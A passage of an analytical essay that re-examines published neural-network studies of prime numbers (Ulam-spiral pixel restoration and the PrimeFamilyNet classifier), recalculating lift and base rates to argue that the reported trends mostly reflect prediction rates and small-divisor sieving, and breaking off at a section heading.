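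*Heuristic Derivation of Prime Number Theorem* (2008) contains a short argument for this rate. Let P be the chance that a number near x is prime. Then x is prime with probability P, and if it is, it divides one in x of the numbers that follow. Moving from x to x + 1 therefore multiplies P by 1 − P/x. This lowers P by P²/x and so raises 1/P by about 1/x. The increases 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/x add up to about ln x, so P is about 1/ln x. The argument isn't a proof, partly because it assumes that a prime x starts ruling out new numbers immediately, although all its multiples below x² are already ruled out by smaller primes.

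Near 25 million, ln n is 17.0, so about one number in 17 (5.9%) is prime. Near 500 million, ln n is 20.0, and the base rate falls to about one in 20 (5.0%). The share of primes among all numbers up to a limit is slightly higher than the share near the limit, because primes are more common among smaller numbers. It is 6.26% up to 25 million and 5.27% up to 500 million, and Dodgson and colleagues use these two figures in their baseline.

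### Restoring the hidden pixels

Dodgson and colleagues made seven spirals, with upper limits of about 25, 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 million. Each number is one pixel, white if prime and black otherwise. The smallest spiral is 5,001 pixels wide and the largest is 22,361. The researchers took 350 non-overlapping blocks of 256×256 pixels from each spiral, using 300 for training and 50 for validation. They chose this block size so that a network could learn both local and larger patterns. The 350 blocks cover more than 90% of the smallest spiral but less than 5% of the largest.

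The seven ranges probably overlap, with the blocks for each drawn from the whole spiral up to its upper limit. The researchers describe the ranges as separate, with the last running from 400 to 500 million. Accuracy is the average of the recall on primes and the recall on composites (numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves), weighted by how common each is, so the share of primes in the blocks can be calculated from the three published figures. For the last range, this share is 5.26%, which is close to the 5.27% among all numbers up to 500 million. Between 400 and 500 million, only about 5.0% of numbers are prime. In the other ranges, the share of primes also matches the share among all numbers up to the limit.

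The network was a U-Net, which condenses an image into a coarse summary and then expands it back to full size. Direct connections carry fine detail from the first half to the second. The condensing half was ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs. Dodgson and colleagues chose a simple model that others could easily replicate, because they cared more about comparing regions of the spiral than about getting the highest score.

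For each block, the network received a random 30% of the pixels and had to restore the complete picture. The researchers set the other 70% to zero, which is also the value of a composite. The input was therefore a black square with about 1,000 to 1,200 white dots, and a black pixel could be either a visible composite or a hidden number of either kind. The input did not identify the number each pixel stood for, but the visible primes were all on one colour of the chessboard, and a thousand of them are more than enough to show which colour that is.

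The target was the complete picture, including the visible pixels. A program that copied the visible primes and marked nothing else would have a precision of 100%, a recall of about 30% and an F1 of 0.46. The best network's F1 was 0.317, so the published scores probably cover only the hidden pixels; otherwise, the networks did worse than this program.

The loss combines cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.5, and a class-balanced term, with a weight of 1. The class-balanced term averages the network's accuracy on primes and its accuracy on composites, using the predicted probabilities rather than the final labels. Primes and composites count equally in this average, so with 5.27% primes, one prime pixel counts as much as 18 composite pixels.

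This balancing affects the results by changing how many pixels the network marks as prime. The researchers count a pixel as marked when the network's output exceeds 50%. Under cross-entropy alone, a network should mark only pixels that are more likely than not to be prime, and few hidden pixels would qualify. If the balanced term enters the loss as 1 minus the balanced accuracy, as it must for training to raise that accuracy, the combined loss is lowest when the network marks every pixel whose chance of being prime exceeds about 13% in the highest range, or about 15% in the lowest. Training on this loss therefore pushes the network to mark many pixels that are probably composite.

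For each range, the researchers trained a network for up to 150 passes through the data and kept the version with the best mean accuracy. They repeated the process three times with different random selections of blocks and averaged the results. They then tested every model on every range, which gives 49 combinations. They resampled the blocks 10,000 times to estimate uncertainty.

### Accuracy rises while F1 falls

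The table shows each model's scores on its own range, with the share of primes up to the range's upper limit for comparison.

| Upper limit (millions) | Share of primes | Accuracy | Precision on primes | Recall on primes | F1 on primes | F1 on composites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.26% | 0.877 | 0.243 | 0.457 | 0.317 | 0.932 |
| 50 | 6.00% | 0.884 | 0.220 | 0.369 | 0.276 | 0.937 |
| 100 | 5.76% | 0.893 | 0.211 | 0.321 | 0.254 | 0.943 |
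| 200 | 5.54% | 0.891 | 0.203 | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.941 |
| 300 | 5.42% | 0.900 | 0.201 | 0.281 | 0.231 | 0.946 |
| 400 | 5.33% | 0.898 | 0.198 | 0.288 | 0.231 | 0.946 |
| 500 | 5.27% | 0.904 | 0.193 | 0.263 | 0.222 | 0.949 |

Accuracy rises from 0.877 to 0.904, with two small dips, while F1 on primes falls from 0.317 to 0.222. Both changes are much larger than the reported uncertainty, which is at most 0.006 for the accuracies and 0.012 for the F1 scores. More than 40% of the fall in F1 comes between the first and second ranges. Dodgson and colleagues noticed the same jump in the training curves, which led them to check whether the higher density of primes among small numbers could explain the results.

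Accuracy and F1 can move in opposite directions because the models for higher ranges mark fewer pixels as prime. The published accuracies and recalls imply the following counts for every 10,000 pixels.

| | Up to 25 million | Up to 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 630 | 526 |
| Primes found | 288 | 138 |
| Primes missed | 342 | 388 |
| Composites marked as prime | 890 | 577 |
| All errors | 1,232 | 965 |

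The first model marks about 12% of the pixels as prime and the last about 7%. The last model misses 46 more primes but raises 313 fewer false alarms, so it makes fewer errors and is more accurate. F1 is 2P / (2P + E), where P is the number of primes found and E is the number of errors. P drops by more than half but E drops by only a fifth, so F1 falls.

The researchers point out that the majority predictor, which here marks every pixel as composite, would be about 94% accurate in the lowest range and 95% in the highest. None of the seven models reaches that level on its own range, so the researchers also report separate scores for primes and composites.

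Dodgson and colleagues also report that the model trained near 500 million did best overall, even on much smaller numbers, but their tables appear to swap the labels for training and test ranges. As printed, this model's accuracy on the lowest range is 0.888, against 0.877 for the model trained there. The accuracy and recalls given for the 0.888 result imply that 5.2% of the pixels were prime, which fits the highest range and not the lowest. If the labels are reversed, the 0.888 belongs to the model trained on the lowest range and tested on the highest, and the model trained near 500 million scores only 0.856 on the lowest range, less than the model trained there. Each model's score on its own range is the same either way.

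### First check: random picks at the known ratio

As a first check, the researchers calculated the expected scores of what they call a naive ratio-aligned baseline, which is the ratio-matched predictor with its prediction rate set to the share of primes. They used 6.26% primes to represent the lowest range and 5.27% to represent the highest.

| | Baseline at 6.26% | Model, up to 25 million | Baseline at 5.27% | Model, up to 500 million |
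|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.883 | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.904 |
| Precision on primes | 0.063 | 0.243 | 0.053 | 0.193 |
| Recall on primes | 0.063 | 0.457 | 0.053 | 0.263 |
| F1 on primes | 0.063 | 0.317 | 0.053 | 0.222 |
| F1 on composites | 0.937 | 0.932 | 0.947 | 0.949 |

The models and the baseline score almost the same on accuracy and on composites. The models do better on primes, with an F1 about five times the baseline's in the lowest range and about four times in the highest. Dodgson and colleagues conclude that the models show some awareness of patterns. The precision figures support this, because marking pixels at random would give a precision close to the base rate. In the highest range, 19.3% of the pixels the model marked were prime, compared with 5.27% of all pixels. The blocks contain far too many pixels for chance to explain the difference.

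The researchers also calculated the effect of using the wrong ratio in the baseline. If 6.26% of the pixels are prime but the baseline marks only 5.27%, its accuracy rises from 0.883 to 0.891 and its F1 on primes falls from 0.063 to 0.057. Accuracy and F1 move in opposite directions, as they do in the trained models, although the baseline uses no information about individual pixels. Even when the baseline's ratio matches the data, its accuracy is higher with 5.27% primes than with 6.26%, because there are fewer primes to get wrong.

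### Second check: marking a fixed share of pixels

In the main experiment, each model could label any number of pixels as prime. In the second check, the researchers ranked the pixels in each image by the model's output and labelled the top 6% as prime, whether or not those outputs exceeded 50%. They describe this method, which they call top-k binarisation, in one place as a new way of reading the outputs of models they had already trained, and in another as a rule they applied during both training and testing of new models.

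A fixed share makes the ranges easier to compare, because a model can no longer change its recall by marking more or fewer pixels. It doesn't make the base rates equal, since the share of primes still falls from range to range. These are the scores of the models on their own ranges:

| Upper limit (millions) | Accuracy | F1 on primes | F1 on composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.917 | 0.211 | 0.956 |
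| 50 | 0.917 | 0.192 | 0.956 |
| 100 | 0.918 | 0.190 | 0.957 |
| 200 | 0.919 | 0.187 | 0.957 |
| 300 | 0.919 | 0.185 | 0.957 |
| 400 | 0.919 | 0.184 | 0.957 |
| 500 | 0.920 | 0.183 | 0.958 |

F1 on primes still falls, from 0.211 to 0.183, and accuracy still rises, from 0.917 to 0.920. Dodgson and colleagues describe this as a smoother version of the same trends, and take it to mean that the models learn how common primes are while learning patterns. But the changes are much smaller than in the main experiment, where F1 fell by 30%. Here it falls by 13%, and two thirds of that fall occurs between the first range and the second.

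The published scores don't quite fit the description of the check. If 6.26% of pixels were prime and the model marked exactly 6% as prime, an F1 of 0.211 would correspond to an accuracy of 0.903, not the reported 0.917. The reported F1 and accuracy scores imply that the models marked between 4% and 5% of pixels as prime. This share is similar in every range, so the check still holds the prediction rate nearly constant, but calculations that assume exactly 6% will be slightly off.

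### The decay comparison and its two conclusions

Dodgson and colleagues then compared how two curves decay across the seven ranges, after rescaling both to the same starting value. One curve shows each model's F1 on primes in its own range. The other shows the density of primes, which is also the F1 of the ratio-aligned baseline.

By the highest range, the share of primes has fallen to 84% of its starting value and the models' F1 to 70%. Much of this gap opens between the first range and the second, but F1 also falls faster than the share of primes after that. Between the 50-million and 500-million ranges, the share of primes drops by 12% and F1 by about 20%.

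The researchers conclude that the models learned patterns, because their F1 fell faster than the density of primes. If the models had relied entirely on the ratio of white to black pixels, the two should have fallen in step. The researchers also conclude that these patterns "dissipate faster than the total proportion of primes drops". On this view, the models' advantage over the baseline comes from regularities in the positions of the primes that weaken as the numbers grow.

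The comparison of precision with the base rate supports the first conclusion regardless of the shapes of the curves. The second conclusion depends on those shapes. It requires F1 to fall faster because of the primes themselves, not because of a change in how the models label pixels, such as the drop in the prediction rate from about 12% to about 7%.

### Order at large numbers

The decay comparison was a check on a larger hypothesis. According to several results and conjectures in number theory, primes look irregular in detail but follow smooth laws on average. Dodgson and colleagues reasoned that if the irregularities average out gradually, networks should find larger primes easier to learn. They predicted that models trained on higher ranges would score better and transfer better to other parts of the spiral.

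Dodgson and colleagues write in the abstract that the rise in accuracy implies "more easily learnable order" near 500 million than below 25 million. This seems to conflict with their finding that patterns fade at large numbers. To reconcile the two, they propose that a model relies more on recognising primes at low numbers, where the effects of divisibility by small primes are strongest, and more on elimination at high numbers, picking out likely composites and treating the rest as prime. As evidence, they cite the higher F1 on primes in the low ranges and the higher F1 on composites in the high ranges.

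Dodgson and colleagues also relate their results to Cramér's model, which treats each number n as prime at random with probability 1/ln n. Real primes depart from this model in systematic ways, the simplest being that no even number above 2 is prime. The researchers suggest that the networks may detect small departures of this kind, which become easier to see among large numbers, where local irregularities are smaller.

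If this reading is right, number theorists could use image networks as a new experimental tool. The researchers propose studying the composites that models repeatedly mistake for primes, since these may lie on diagonals rich in primes or have few factors. They also propose comparing what models learn at different scales, and using the method to look for patterns in the strong and weak primes that matter in cryptography.

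## Prime numbers as images: does the decay comparison hold?

Dodgson and colleagues compared their networks' F1 on primes with the share of numbers that are prime, and inferred that patterns in the primes fade. That share equals a random picker's F1 only if the picker marks exactly as many pixels as there are primes. On its own range, each of the seven networks marked between 1.4 and 1.9 times as many pixels as there were primes, and this ratio was lower in the higher ranges. F1 could therefore fall because the networks marked fewer pixels or because they chose them less well.

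Lift, which is precision divided by the base rate, separates the two. Dodgson and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, but not lift or prediction rates. The lifts, prediction rates and matched baselines below are calculated from their published figures.

### Which numbers the baseline should count

The baseline for the highest range uses 5.27%, the share of primes among all numbers below 500 million, but the paper describes the range as starting at 400 million. In the spiral, the numbers from 400 to 500 million would form a square frame about 1,180 pixels thick around all the smaller numbers, and primes are slightly rarer in that frame than among all numbers below 500 million.

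The reference page *Tables of values of pi(x) and of pi2(x)* explains that the number of primes in an interval is the count up to its upper end minus the count up to its lower end. OEIS's *Number of primes less than n·10⁸* lists 21,336,326 primes below 400 million and 26,355,867 below 500 million, so 5,019,541 of the 100 million numbers in that interval are prime, or 5.02%.

The approximation x/(ln x − 1) in PrimePages' *How Many Primes are There?* is accurate enough to estimate the number of primes below 25 million and 50 million. At 100 million, it is 0.4% below the true count. Raising its estimates by the same 0.4% gives about 1.565 million primes below 25 million and 3.000 million below 50 million.

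The table compares these densities with the share of primes in the images given to the networks. The last column gives the average share implied by the scores of the seven networks tested on each range.

| Upper limit (millions) | Primes among all numbers up to the limit | Primes within the stated range | Primes in the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.26% | 6.26% | 6.26% |
| 50 | 6.00% | 5.74% | 5.97% |
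| 100 | 5.76% | 5.52% | 5.68% |
| 200 | 5.54% | 5.32% | 5.53% |
| 300 | 5.42% | 5.17% | 5.43% |
| 400 | 5.33% | 5.08% | 5.39% |
| 500 | 5.27% | 5.02% | 5.24% |

The share of primes in the test images is within 0.08 percentage points of the share among all numbers up to the limit. From the second range on, it is 0.16 to 0.31 points higher than the share in the stated ranges. The blocks therefore almost certainly came from the whole of each spiral. For those blocks, 5.27% is the right base rate, although it would be wrong for the range the paper describes.

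The same calculation supports the suspicion that the paper's tables swap the labels for training and test ranges. The share of primes stays between 6.17% and 6.30% in all seven rows of the column headed 25 million, and between 5.20% and 5.28% in the column headed 500 million. This share depends on the test images, so the columns must be the test ranges.

### Precision falls in step with the share of primes

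The next table gives each network's lift, which is its precision on its own range divided by the base rate. It shows the lift for both densities because the conclusion should not depend on which description of the blocks is right. The prediction rates use the share of primes up to the limit.

| Upper limit (millions) | Precision | Lift over the share up to the limit | Lift over the share within the range | Prediction rate |
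|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.243 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 11.8% |
| 50 | 0.220 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 10.1% |
| 100 | 0.211 | 3.66 | 3.82 | 8.8% |
| 200 | 0.203 | 3.66 | 3.81 | 9.1% |
| 300 | 0.201 | 3.70 | 3.88 | 7.6% |
| 400 | 0.198 | 3.71 | 3.89 | 7.8% |
| 500 | 0.193 | 3.66 | 3.85 | 7.2% |

If the blocks came only from the stated ranges, lift would stay between 3.8 and 3.9. With the shares that fit the images, lift drops from 3.88 to 3.67 after the first range and then stays level. Between the second range and the last, precision falls by 12.3% and the share of primes by 12.2%.

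The published uncertainty in precision is about 2%, or roughly 0.08 in lift. The drop after the first range is larger than this and is probably real. The small changes among the later ranges are well within the margin.

A pixel that a network marks is about 3.7 times as likely to be prime as a random pixel, whether the numbers run up to 50 million or 500 million. If the networks' patterns weakened steadily as numbers grew, this ratio should have fallen across the six higher ranges too.

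### Why F1 fell faster

Precision equals lift times the base rate π, and recall equals lift times the prediction rate q. Putting both into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = lift × 2πq/(π + q)

The second factor is the F1 of a random picker that marks as many pixels as the network does. The network's F1 can therefore fall because primes become rarer, because the network marks fewer pixels, or because its lift declines, and the decay comparison corrects only for primes becoming rarer.

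| | Up to 25 million | Up to 500 million | End as share of start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of primes | 6.26% | 5.27% | 84% |
| Network's prediction rate | 11.8% | 7.2% | 61% |
| F1 of random picks at that rate | 0.082 | 0.061 | 74% |
| Network's lift | 3.88 | 3.66 | 94% |
| Network's F1 | 0.317 | 0.222 | 70% |

A random picker that matched the networks' prediction rates would lose 26% of its F1, even though it uses no patterns in either the first or the last range. The share of primes falls by only 16%. About two thirds of the difference between the decline in the networks' F1 and the decline in the share of primes comes from the lower prediction rate, and the other third comes from the drop in lift after the first range.

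Dodgson and colleagues could reply that the lower prediction rate is a sign of fading patterns, because networks that are less sure which pixels are prime will mark fewer pixels as prime. This is possible, but rarer primes would lower the outputs even if the patterns were equally strong. The prediction rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Their second check was meant to mark the top 6% of pixels in every image, and it comes closer to doing so because its prediction rate is nearly constant. F1 falls from 0.211 to 0.183, which is 87% of its starting value, while the share of primes falls slightly more, to 84%. By the reasoning of the decay comparison, this would mean that the patterns become stronger at large numbers, the opposite of the main experiment's result.

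Neither reading is right, because a random picker that labels a fixed 6% of numbers as prime doesn't lose F1 in proportion to the share of primes either. Its F1 falls from 0.061 to 0.056, which is 92% of the starting value. Dividing the networks' F1 by the random picker's gives a lift of 3.44 in the lowest range, 3.20 in the second and 3.26 in the highest.

These lifts assume that the networks marked exactly 6% of the pixels, which doesn't fit the reported accuracies. The prediction rates that do fit are between 4% and 5%, and they give lifts of 4.16, 3.85 and 3.76 for the same three ranges. Under both assumptions, most or all of the decline comes between the first and second ranges. The later 2% drop, from 3.85 to 3.76, is about as large as the rounding error in the published scores.

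### Testing one network on every range

Each point on the F1 curve comes from a different network, tested on the range it trained on. A change along the curve may therefore come from the numbers in the test images or from differences in what the networks learned. Testing one network on every range removes the second possibility, and the published tables include the scores for this comparison. The figures below use the corrected labels.

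| | Network trained up to 25 million | Network trained up to 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on numbers up to 25 million | 0.317 | 0.301 |
| F1 on numbers up to 500 million | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| F1, end as share of start | 80% | 74% |
| Prediction rate | 11.8%, then 9.8% | 14.4%, then 7.2% |
| Lift | 3.88, then 3.71 | 3.46, then 3.66 |

The F1 of the network trained on the smallest numbers falls to 80% of its starting value, while the curve that runs through seven different networks falls to 70%. Outside its training range, the first network's F1 falls about as much as the share of primes does, by 12.7% compared with 12.2% from the second range to the last. Under the labels as printed, the contrast between the single network and the curve would be larger, because the F1 of the network trained below 25 million would be 0.301 on the highest range, 95% of its starting value.

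The network trained on the highest range is a counterexample to the decay comparison. Its lift rises from 3.46 to 3.66 as the test numbers grow, even though its F1 falls faster than the share of primes, which by the decay comparison should mean that its patterns are fading. F1 falls because the network marks half as large a share of pixels in the highest range as in the lowest.

On the highest range, the network trained below 25 million also does better than the one trained on that range. It marks more pixels, 9.8% against 7.2%, and a slightly larger share of them are prime, 19.6% against 19.3%. The network trained on the highest range could therefore have marked more pixels without losing precision if it had learned what the other one did, so its low recall is not a limit set by the primes.

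The network trained on the smallest numbers has the highest F1 on all seven test ranges, both in the main experiment and in the check with a fixed share of pixels. The researchers had predicted the reverse, that networks trained on larger primes would generalise better.

Only the network trained on numbers below 25 million has a higher lift there than elsewhere. The other six have lifts between 3.46 and 3.62 on those numbers, lower than on their own ranges. They also mark more pixels there, which could pull their lift down, but the check with a fixed share gives a similar result. In that check, the F1 on the lowest range is 0.211 for the network trained there and between 0.190 and 0.194 for the others.

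The drop after the first range may therefore come more from training than from a general loss of pattern. Small numbers may contain regularities that the other networks had no chance to learn. The layout of the blocks may also explain the drop. In the smallest spiral, the blocks cover more than 90% of the picture, so most validation blocks border training blocks and the same diagonals run through both. In the largest spiral, the blocks are scattered over a picture 20 times the size.

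### Striking out multiples of small numbers

Picking among odd numbers gives a lift of 2 at every scale. Also discarding the multiples of a larger prime p leaves (p − 1)/p of the remaining numbers and removes no prime except p itself, so it multiplies the lift by p/(p − 1).

| Multiples discarded | Numbers left | Lift | Precision with 6.26% primes | Precision with 5.27% primes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
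| 2 | 50.0% | 2 | 12.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 and 3 | 33.3% | 3 | 18.8% | 15.8% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 26.7% | 3.75 | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 22.9% | 4.375 | 27.4% | 23.1% |

The networks' precision was 24.3% in the lowest range and 19.3% in the highest, close to the row for 2, 3 and 5. That row gives the results of a predictor built from conditional base rates, which picks at random from the numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. If it also marks the same share of pixels as the networks, it nearly reproduces all their scores on primes.

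| | Random picks after discarding multiples of 2, 3 and 5 | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 million: precision | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Up to 25 million: recall | 0.442 | 0.457 |
| Up to 25 million: F1 | 0.307 | 0.317 |
| Up to 500 million: precision | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Up to 500 million: recall | 0.268 | 0.263 |
| Up to 500 million: F1 | 0.228 | 0.222 |

This predictor's F1 falls to 74% of its starting value, while the share of primes falls only to 84% of its own. The decay comparison would therefore indicate a fading pattern here too, even though the predictor uses the same three divisors throughout and its lift never changes.

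A network could in principle find these multiples without knowing which number each pixel stands for. In the right-hand arm of the spiral, the number x columns right of the centre and y rows up is 4x² − 3x + 1 + y. At x = 2 and y = −1, for example, the formula gives 10. The number's remainder after dividing by 3 depends only on the remainders of x and y, so the multiples of 3 form a pattern that repeats every three pixels in both directions. The other arms have similar formulas, and the same reasoning works for 5 and 7.

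The visible primes show where in the pattern the multiples lie. A block from the highest range has about 1,040 visible primes. The pattern of multiples of 3 repeats in tiles of three pixels by three. Three of the nine positions in a tile hold only multiples of 3, so they never contain a prime, and the other six hold about 170 visible primes each across the block. The tile for 7 has 49 positions, and the 42 that can hold primes have about 25 visible ones each, so a position with none is still unlikely to be empty by chance.

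The match in lift doesn't prove the networks worked this way. A network could reach the same lift by favouring prime-rich diagonals, or by recognising multiples of many numbers in some parts of the image and only even numbers elsewhere. If Hardy and Littlewood's conjecture is right, the prime-rich diagonals also keep a constant advantage over random numbers of similar size, so we can't tell the two methods apart by lift alone.

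There is also some evidence that the networks did not learn a complete sieve of this kind. After the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 are removed, each remaining number has a 20% to 23% chance of being prime. The training loss favors marking any pixel whose chance of being prime exceeds about 13% to 15%. A network that had learned to exclude all multiples of the three divisors should therefore have marked every remaining pixel, 26.7% of the image, and found nearly every prime. Its F1 would have been 0.38 in the lowest range and 0.33 in the highest. The actual networks marked 7% to 12% of the pixels and had lower F1 scores in both ranges, so they had probably learned to exclude only some of these multiples, or relied on something else as well.

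The numbers a network wrongly marks as prime could show whether it has learned to discard multiples of 3. About a third of its marks would fall on those multiples if it picked odd numbers at random, and almost none would if it had learned to discard them. Another test would use artificial spirals in which the white pixels fall at random among the numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. If a network did as well on these as on the real spirals, it would not need any further pattern in the primes to reach its score.

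Small divisors may explain results outside the spiral too. In *Exploring Prime Number Classification*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained neural networks on consecutive integers written in a sparse code. They report recall of over 99% on primes and 79% on other numbers. Rejecting all multiples of 2, 3 or 5 keeps every prime except those three. It also rejects 79.6% of the non-primes below one million and 78.6% of those below ten million, calculated from the prime counts on PrimePages. These rates are close to the networks' recall, although other rules could produce the same results.

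*Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024) argues, by contrast, that primes are random in a technical sense that rules out learning to predict them from examples. It tests this by applying XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to integers of 18 and 24 binary digits. XGBoost found 34% of the primes at the smaller size and 35% at the larger, while the share of primes among the integers fell from 8.8% to 6.4%. The paper concludes that this is no better than guessing.

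A random guesser would find a third of the primes only if it marked a third of all numbers as prime, so that verdict depends on how often the model predicts "prime". The general claim is also too strong, because a classifier that uses only the last binary digit, which shows whether a number is odd, already has a lift of 2.

### If the scores include the visible pixels

All the lifts above assume that the published scores cover only the hidden pixels, which Dodgson and colleagues don't specify. If the scores cover the whole picture, every network did worse than a program that only copies the visible primes.

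The evidence for pattern learning would then be much weaker. Of every 10,000 pixels in the lowest range, about 630 are prime, and 189 of those are visible. The network marked 1,178 pixels, and 288 of those were prime. If it copied all 189 visible primes, its other 989 marks hit 99 primes, a precision of 10.0%. Random marks on black pixels at odd-numbered positions would have a precision of 9.2%. Copying and parity would account for nearly all of the network's apparent skill.

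In the highest range, a network could match the published figures without even learning the chessboard pattern, by copying about 73% of the visible primes and marking black pixels at random.

It is hard to explain why a trained network would copy only 73% of the visible primes. A white pixel in the input is certain to be prime, and the training target rewards copying it. A network that copied every visible prime would have a recall of at least 30% on the whole picture, apart from small variations in how many primes are visible. Recall is lower than that in 15 of the 49 combinations of training and test range, with a minimum of 24.9%. The scores therefore probably cover only hidden pixels. This could be checked in the scoring code, since the paper names a public code repository.

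### What remains of the conclusions

If the scores exclude the visible pixels, the networks learned something about where primes lie. The evidence for this is their precision, which is 3.7 to 3.9 times the base rate, rather than how fast F1 falls.

The claim that the learned patterns fade faster than the primes thin out has little support. Lift drops by about 5% after the lowest range and is flat from 50 to 500 million. Even this drop may not be a property of the primes, since it appears only in the network trained on the smallest numbers.

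The researchers' claim that order is easier to learn near 500 million rests on a rise in accuracy from 0.877 to 0.904. Random picks at the networks' own prediction rates would improve more, from 0.834 to 0.883, so the networks' advantage shrinks from 4.2 percentage points to 2.0. The smaller advantage doesn't show that the patterns fade either, because a network with constant lift also gains less accuracy over random picks when primes are rarer and it marks fewer pixels.

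Prediction rates also explain the apparent switch from recognising primes to eliminating composites. The networks' F1 on composites rises from 0.932 to 0.949. Random picks at the same prediction rates, which involve no strategy, show a larger rise, from 0.909 to 0.938.

Dodgson and colleagues posted the paper on 9 September 2025, and its page lists no revised version. They propose studying the composites that networks repeatedly mistake for primes. That would be a good next step, and it could start with counting how many of those composites are multiples of 3, 5 and 7.

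## Prime families at larger scales: what a rising recall shows

The networks trained on Ulam spirals found a smaller share of the primes as the numbers grew, largely because they marked fewer pixels. PrimeFamilyNet, which Kakkar presented in April 2026, shows the opposite trend for isolated primes, which have no other prime two places away. Its recall on them rose from 0.809 near 500 million to 0.984 near 10¹⁶, although Kakkar trained it only on numbers up to 10⁹. Kakkar concludes that the network learned real arithmetic structure and that its decisions became sharper at larger scales.

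### The experiment

PrimeFamilyNet takes a number p that is already known to be prime and estimates whether it belongs to each of seven families. A twin prime has another prime at p − 2 or p + 2, and an isolated prime has neither. The other families are cousin primes (another prime 4 away), sexy primes (another prime 6 away), Sophie Germain primes (2p + 1 is also prime), safe primes ((p − 1)/2 is also prime) and Chen primes (p + 2 is prime or a product of two primes).

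The inputs include the remainders of p after division by small primes and by products such as 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, and the gap between p and the previous prime. Kakkar withheld the gap to the next prime, which would reveal many of the answers. Each family has its own output, and the network assigns p to a family when that output exceeds 50%. The training loss gives extra weight to the positive cases of rare families.

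Twin primes thin out faster than primes do. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured a formula for the number of twin pairs. According to PrimePages' *Twin Primes*, it gives 27,411,417 pairs below 10¹⁰, where the true count is 27,412,679. The formula implies that near a large number n, the share of primes p for which p + 2 is also prime is about 1.32/ln n. The share for which p − 2 is prime is about the same, so the share of primes that are twins is about 2.64/ln n. The table uses this estimate. In Kakkar's test data the share is slightly lower, falling from 12.9% at the smallest scale to 6.9% at the largest.

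| Numbers near | Twins among primes (estimate) | Isolated among primes (estimate) | Recall on twins | Recall on isolated primes | Recall sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁸ | 13.2% | 86.8% | 0.943 | 0.809 | 0.752 |
| 10¹⁰ | 11.5% | 88.5% | 0.887 | 0.833 | 0.720 |
| 10¹² | 9.6% | 90.4% | 0.764 | 0.887 | 0.651 |
| 10¹⁴ | 8.2% | 91.8% | 0.639 | 0.944 | 0.583 |
| 10¹⁶ | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.527 | 0.984 | 0.511 |

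Isolated primes are the only family whose recall is higher at the largest scale than at the smallest.

### The argument that recall is immune to base rates

Kakkar anticipates the objection that isolated primes also became more common, from 87.1% to 93.1% of the test cases. Recall on isolated primes counts only isolated primes, so adding or removing twins changes precision and F1 but not this recall. Kakkar infers that the rise in recall must be a real improvement on isolated primes, caused by a sharper decision boundary.

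The first half of the argument is correct. The rise in recall shows that the network's behaviour changed, because a different mix of cases could not have raised recall if the network treated each isolated prime at 10¹⁶ as it treats a similar one at 5 × 10⁸.

A network can raise its recall on a label by giving that label more often, so the rise in recall on isolated primes doesn't show that the boundary became sharper. We also need the recall on twins, which fell by 0.416 while the recall on isolated primes rose by 0.175. The recall sum, which is 0 for random picking however often each label is picked, fell from 0.752 to 0.511.

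This sum is only a rough guide because it combines two separate outputs, and the network can label the same prime both twin and isolated, or neither. Kakkar also reports F1 scores at the smallest scale, averaged over three training runs, which make it possible to check how much this matters there. The twin output has a recall of 0.970 and an F1 of 0.559, which imply a precision of 39%. It therefore marks about 32% of all primes as twins and correctly leaves 78% of the isolated primes unmarked. The isolated output's recall is also 78%. The two outputs are thus nearly complementary at this scale, though they may be less so at larger ones.

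If they remain mirror images, the network classifies 71% of primes as isolated at the smallest scale and 95% at the largest. Of the primes it classifies as isolated, 1.0% are twins at the smallest scale and 3.4% at the largest. This error rate more than triples even though twins become about half as common.

The three training runs show the same trade-off with somewhat smaller losses. Their average recall rises from 0.779 to 0.958 on isolated primes but falls from 0.970 to 0.611 on twins, and the recall sum falls from 0.749 to 0.569.

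### A rule that uses only the previous gap

Any three consecutive odd numbers include a multiple of 3, so a prime above 5 can have a twin on only one side. The upper member of a twin pair is easy to recognise from the network's input because the previous prime is exactly 2 below it. The previous gap doesn't identify the lower member, because its twin is the next prime.

A simple rule labels a prime p as a twin if the previous prime is p − 2, and as isolated otherwise. The rule finds the upper member of every twin pair but no lower member, so its recall on twins is 0.5. It never labels an isolated prime as a twin, so its recall on isolated primes is 1.0. Both figures are the same at every scale. At 10¹⁶, the network's recall is close to the rule's, at 0.527 on twins and 0.984 on isolated primes.

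One of Kakkar's variants matches the rule exactly. This network was trained with focal loss, which reduces the weight of cases the model already gets right, and at 10¹² its recall is 0.500 on twin primes and 1.000 on isolated primes. Its recall on cousin primes is also 0.500, as expected from a rule that checks for a previous gap of 4. Its recall is 0 on Sophie Germain and safe primes, which no previous gap can confirm. The variant's scores on twins and isolated primes are close to those the main network reaches at numbers four orders of magnitude larger, although Kakkar treats the variant as a failure of the loss function.

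Suppose the main network finds every upper member, as the rule does. The other members it finds must then be lower members, and they show what it does when the gap does not determine the answer. The next table shows this behavior, as calculated from the published recalls, again assuming that the two outputs are mirror images.

| Numbers near | Lower members found | Isolated primes called twins | Ratio |
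|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁸ | 88.6% | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 10¹⁰ | 77.4% | 16.7% | 4.6 |
| 10¹² | 52.8% | 11.3% | 4.7 |
| 10¹⁴ | 27.8% | 5.6% | 5.0 |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.4% | 1.6% | 3.4 |

Random picks would give a ratio of 1. The ratio stays between 4.6 and 5.0 over the first four scales, while the share of lower members found drops by two thirds. The last value is based on very few finds, and the average of the three training runs at that scale is 5.3. The network therefore makes far fewer guesses about lower members, but those guesses remain about as good. On these figures, the boundary moved but did not become clearly sharper or blurrier.

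### Why the network calls fewer primes twins

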